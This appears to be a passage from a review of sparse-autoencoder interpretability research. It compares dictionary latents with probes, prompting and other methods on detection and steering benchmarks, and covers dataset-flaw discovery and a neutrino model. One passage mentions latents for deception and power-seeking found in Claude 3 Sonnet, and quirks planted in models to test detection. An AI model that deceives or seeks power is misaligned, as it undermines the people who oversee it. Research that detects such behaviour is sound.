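After these and other negative results, the team gave lower priority to basic research on sparse autoencoders. Smith and colleagues argued that if dictionaries were a big step forward, it shouldn't be so hard to find tasks where they beat simpler methods, though they didn't regard any one failure as decisive. They kept using dictionaries, particularly to investigate puzzling behaviour. Google DeepMind later released Gemma Scope 2 for its Gemma 3 models.

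### Many methods on the same 500 concepts

AxBench covers more methods and measures both detection and steering. Wu and colleagues sampled 500 concepts per layer from written descriptions of Gemma Scope latents and had a language model write texts that included each concept. The supervised methods got 144 labelled examples per concept. The table gives averages over two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. The steering score runs from 0 to 2.

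| Method | Detection AUC | Steering score |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Latent chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Latent chosen with labels | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| PCA on differences between pairs | 0.712 | 0.127 |
| PCA on positive examples | 0.652 | 0.105 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
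| Word counts | 0.914 | – |
| Integrated gradients | 0.426 | – |

LoRA fine-tunes a model by training a small set of extra weights. ReFT-r1, the researchers' own method, trains one direction to detect and steer at the same time.

A classifier that only counts the words in a text, without using the model's activations, did about as well at detection as the best latent chosen with labels (row for word counts). Vocabulary is enough for most of this task, so a high score isn't strong evidence that a method has found an abstract concept in the network. Classifiers may also have done well partly by learning to recognise the writer, because GPT-4o-mini wrote the positive training examples and the Gemma model under study wrote the negative ones. The test data limit this shortcut by including negative examples that GPT-4o-mini wrote using the same words in a different sense.

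Drawing the concepts from latent descriptions can work against the dictionary, even though it might seem to favour it. If a description is wrong, the supervised methods still learn the concept it names, while the latent is tested on a concept it never represented. Using labels to choose latents removes much of this problem, which may be why it raised the AUC so much.

Zou, Phan and colleagues used the pair-based variant of PCA to read truthfulness from matched prompts. The method's main advantage is that the researcher controls what varies within a pair. Wu and colleagues gave up this advantage by pairing their texts at random, so the two texts in a pair could differ in many ways.

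Integrated gradients did worse than chance, tending to score texts without the concept higher than texts with it. The researchers applied it by training a classifier on the activations and attributing the classifier's output to individual tokens. A linear probe on activations from the same layers reached 0.940, so the low score more likely reflects how they trained the classifier or combined the token scores than a lack of information in the activations. The result is weak evidence of how well integrated gradients explains a prediction, which is its intended use.

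Making positive examples rare, as they are in ordinary text, didn't change the ranking of the methods much. When about 1% of examples were positive, the sparse autoencoder latents still did poorly, even though a sparse representation might seem well suited to rare concepts.

### Steering

To measure steering, Wu and colleagues gave the model ordinary instructions while pushing its activations towards a concept. A language model then rated each response 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings:

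score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

If any rating is 0, the overall score is 0.

Jørgensen and Hansen, who later used the same ratings, give two examples. When they strengthened a latent for alcohol and asked how to say "good evening" in French, the model answered correctly but added a warning to drink responsibly. The response scored 2 for the concept, 2 for the instruction and 1 for fluency, giving an overall score of 1.5. When they strengthened a latent for China and asked what to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, the model described Beijing. That response scored 2 for the concept but 0 overall, because it ignored the question.

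Prompting the model to include the concept worked best in AxBench. Its lead was larger on the bigger model, Gemma-2-9B, where it scored about 1.07 and difference in means scored 0.32 at its better layer. Difference in means beat sparse autoencoder latents by a smaller margin, with a win rate of 58.7% when ties count as half a win.

The linear probe was nearly the best method for detecting concepts but one of the worst for steering. Difference in means detected concepts equally well and steered more than twice as well as the probe. This fits the earlier distinction between filters and patterns, since difference in means estimates the pattern.

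Similarly, within the dictionary, using labels to choose latents greatly improved detection but slightly lowered their steering score. Detection uses a latent's encoder row and steering uses its decoder column, so selecting latents for accurate detection tests only the row.

Jørgensen and Hansen suspected that the latents had low steering scores in large part because their labels were bad. They replaced the automatic descriptions with tags from 11 Stack Exchange sites and kept the 50 best-matched latent-tag pairs per site. They also discarded latents that seemed to have little effect on the model's output, then tested the rest at two layers of Gemma-2-9B.

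At several sites, steering scored about as well as LoRA had for this model in AxBench, which was about 0.6. As a check, they steered with 100 random latents under their original descriptions and got scores largely consistent with the low ones in AxBench. Prompting still did better than steering, but they note that prompting is a hard baseline to match because the model was trained to follow instructions.

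The result is a weaker rebuttal than it seems, because Jørgensen and Hansen took the scores for LoRA and difference in means from AxBench and didn't run either method on their own concepts, which were Stack Exchange tags. Prompting also improved with these tags, which suggests that they were easier to work with than the AxBench concepts, and the other two methods might have improved for the same reason. A direct test would train both on the tags.

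Some of the gain also comes from selection. AxBench used a sample of latents, while Jørgensen and Hansen kept the ones that best matched a tag. Even with their original descriptions restored, the selected latents steered better than random ones. So Jørgensen and Hansen's results describe the best latents in a dictionary rather than the typical ones that AxBench averaged over.

Steering strength is a less likely explanation. Jørgensen and Hansen chose a strength for each latent and write that AxBench used a single strength for all latents, but according to the AxBench paper, Wu and colleagues also chose the strength separately for each concept. Jørgensen and Hansen's choices were probably less noisy, because they used 15 instructions at a time and averaged over repeated splits, while Wu and colleagues used only five instructions.

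The strongest evidence for the new labels is that the gap between steering and prompting nearly closed on the concept rating, the only one of the three ratings that depends on the label. Although the labels came from texts that activate a latent, they often predicted what the latent would add to the output. This was still largely true when Jørgensen and Hansen skipped the step that discarded latents with little effect. They didn't manage to steer Llama-3.1-8B well, so the finding may not extend beyond Gemma.

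The language model used as a judge is another source of error. Steering with a latent labelled "cavalry" once made the model write about a hungry horse in response to a sentence about a chicken, and the judge scored the output 0 for the concept. In a small trial by Jørgensen and Hansen, Danish students tended to give some higher ratings than the judge did. The trial showed no clear sign that the judge favoured one method over another, but it was too small to rule this out.

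CLaS-Bench, the benchmark for controlling a model's output language, is closer to a test of the dictionary itself because difference in means was used on both the original activations and the latents. Lamsiyah and colleagues report that on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the method scored about twice as high on the activations as on the latents. The score combines using the right language with giving a relevant answer. Both versions need labels to compute the averages, so labels can't explain the gap. The difference in layers and the information the dictionary loses might each explain part of it.

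Gains from steering can also depend on the prompt. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe an experiment with sentiment circuits in Gemma-2-2B, where steering raised the F1 score on film reviews by 37.19 points with one prompt template but only 2.96 points with another.

Latents have sometimes done better when the aim is to suppress something specific. Kantamneni and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Karvonen and colleagues that tried to stop a model from writing regular expressions, the search patterns used in code. When labelled data were scarce, ablating latents worked better than the baselines. Smith and colleagues consider such successes somewhat contrived, because a dictionary is likely to capture such a simple concept. Another 2024 study found that editing latents was less effective than the baselines at suppressing knowledge about biological weapons, a harder target.

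A stricter test is to change one property of something the model knows without changing its other properties. Chaudhary and Geiger tried this in 2024 with geographic facts in GPT-2 Small, and Kantamneni and colleagues report that sparse autoencoder latents separated the facts less well than individual neurons did. This is a worse result for sparse autoencoders than losing to a supervised direction, because using neurons requires no labels and no autoencoder training.

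### Finding what nobody asked for

Unlike probes and difference in means, a dictionary can reveal concepts that nobody chose in advance. Two groups found problems in their own data this way. Smith and colleagues noticed that one of the latents that best separated harmful prompts from harmless ones responded to question marks. All their harmful examples were instructions, while the harmless set included questions. They corrected this before training the linear probe that later beat the latents, so the dictionary contributed to the probe's score.

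Kantamneni and colleagues found a similar flaw in a dataset for distinguishing human writing from ChatGPT text. A latent that responded mainly to full stops and other punctuation had an AUC of 0.82. The ChatGPT texts were more likely to end in a full stop, while the human ones were more likely to end in a space.

The researchers then looked for the same flaw without a dictionary. They ran an ordinary logistic regression probe over 2.8 million tokens of other text and found that it responded most strongly to punctuation, so a probe can also reveal the flaw. But they already knew what to look for, which made the flaw easier to find with the probe. To measure how much a dictionary helps, one could give the dataset to two groups who don't know about the flaw, one with the latents and one with only the probe, and compare how long each takes to find it.

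They also studied CoLA, a standard set of sentences labelled as grammatical or not. One latent that seemed to respond to bad grammar often disagreed with the labels, and many of the disputed sentences were in fact ungrammatical. The researchers then had three language models judge 1,000 CoLA sentences, and the majority vote contradicted 25% of the labels. Human judges in a similar check had contradicted 13%, so some of the disagreement may come from the language models' mistakes.

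The latent and a logistic regression probe were about equally accurate when measured against the majority vote. But on the sentences where the vote contradicted the label, the latent did considerably better. Both results can hold only if the latent did worse on the other sentences. For example, suppose both methods are 75% accurate overall:

| Method | Mislabelled quarter | Other three quarters | Overall |
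|---|---|---|---|
| Latent | 60% | 80% | 75% |
| Logistic regression | 30% | 90% | 75% |

These percentages are invented, but the trade-off must exist whenever the overall accuracies are equal. Because the labels were used only to select the latent, wrong labels influence it less, but it also benefits less from correct ones. The latent is therefore useful for finding suspicious labels, though the logistic regression probe also identified many of the mislabelled sentences.

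Descriptions can mislead people who use latents for discovery. One latent identified places in Italy with an AUC of 0.989, but its automatic description was about the names of researchers and scientific authors. Someone searching the descriptions for "Italy" would have missed it. In another task, the best latent for recognising headlines from the Obama years responded to strings of numbers, according to its description. The dataset could be flawed or the description could be wrong, and one has to read the texts to find out.

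Discovery may still be the best reason to train a dictionary. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite Peng and colleagues (2025), who argue that latents can support exploration even if they perform worse than other methods on tasks chosen in advance. Smith and colleagues also point out that the dictionary can come from a different model than the one you plan to use, since a flaw in a dataset is the same for any model. You could therefore use a small open model with a ready-made dictionary to check data for a larger one.

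A concept discovered in a model is harder to verify than a flaw discovered in data. Templeton and colleagues found latents in Claude 3 Sonnet for deception, power-seeking and security flaws in code without labelling training examples of each. They warn that a model can represent lying without actually lying. Researchers can train a quirk into a model to have a known answer to check against. But the results depend on how they train it in, so success on one planted quirk isn't strong evidence that a method will find a behaviour that arose naturally.

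### Several methods on the same activations

Researchers can also combine methods. Physics models are well suited to this because their concepts have exact definitions. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (Bonnet-Guerrini, Ioannou-Nikolaides et al., 2026) studied a transformer that estimates the direction a neutrino came from, using data from IceCube, a detector in the Antarctic ice that records light from passing particles. The transformer summarises each event in a vector of 256 numbers, and its final stage, the direction head, receives only that vector. The researchers analysed the vector with a sparse autoencoder, probes and principal components.

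They used separate sets of events to train the dictionary, find candidate latents, test them and run interventions, and they repeated the analysis with four dictionaries trained from different random starts. This guards against chance matches and latents that appear in only one run. They found latents for event brightness, signal quality, the amount of probable noise and aspects of the detector's geometry.

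Yet the direction head hardly used these latents. Removing or overwriting them, one at a time or in groups, left the predicted direction almost unchanged. Poor reconstruction can't explain this, because replacing the vector with the dictionary's reconstruction moved the prediction by only 0.65 degrees on average, while replacing it with the average vector moved it by 56 degrees. The information also couldn't have reached the head by another route, since the vector is its only input. The head was mostly sensitive to a single direction in its input space, which had no simple physical meaning.

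Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues then kept the rest of the model fixed and trained a second head to predict the size of the error in the direction. Unlike the first head, this one depended on the latents for signal quality and brightness. As with the two small networks at the start, the two heads of this real model received identical activations but used them differently. No analysis of the 256 numbers alone could have shown which latents mattered, because the answer was different for each head.

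When the researchers used the second head to pick the most reliable 20% of events, the median error was 3.2 degrees, compared with 20.2 degrees when they picked events by the best single detector measurement. That comparison doesn't measure the benefit of the dictionary, because the second head takes the whole vector as input and one could train it without a sparse autoencoder. The researchers learned from the dictionary that the vector contained information about signal quality that the direction head wasn't using. A probe for signal quality, followed by the same interventions, could have shown this too, but only if somebody had thought to test for it.
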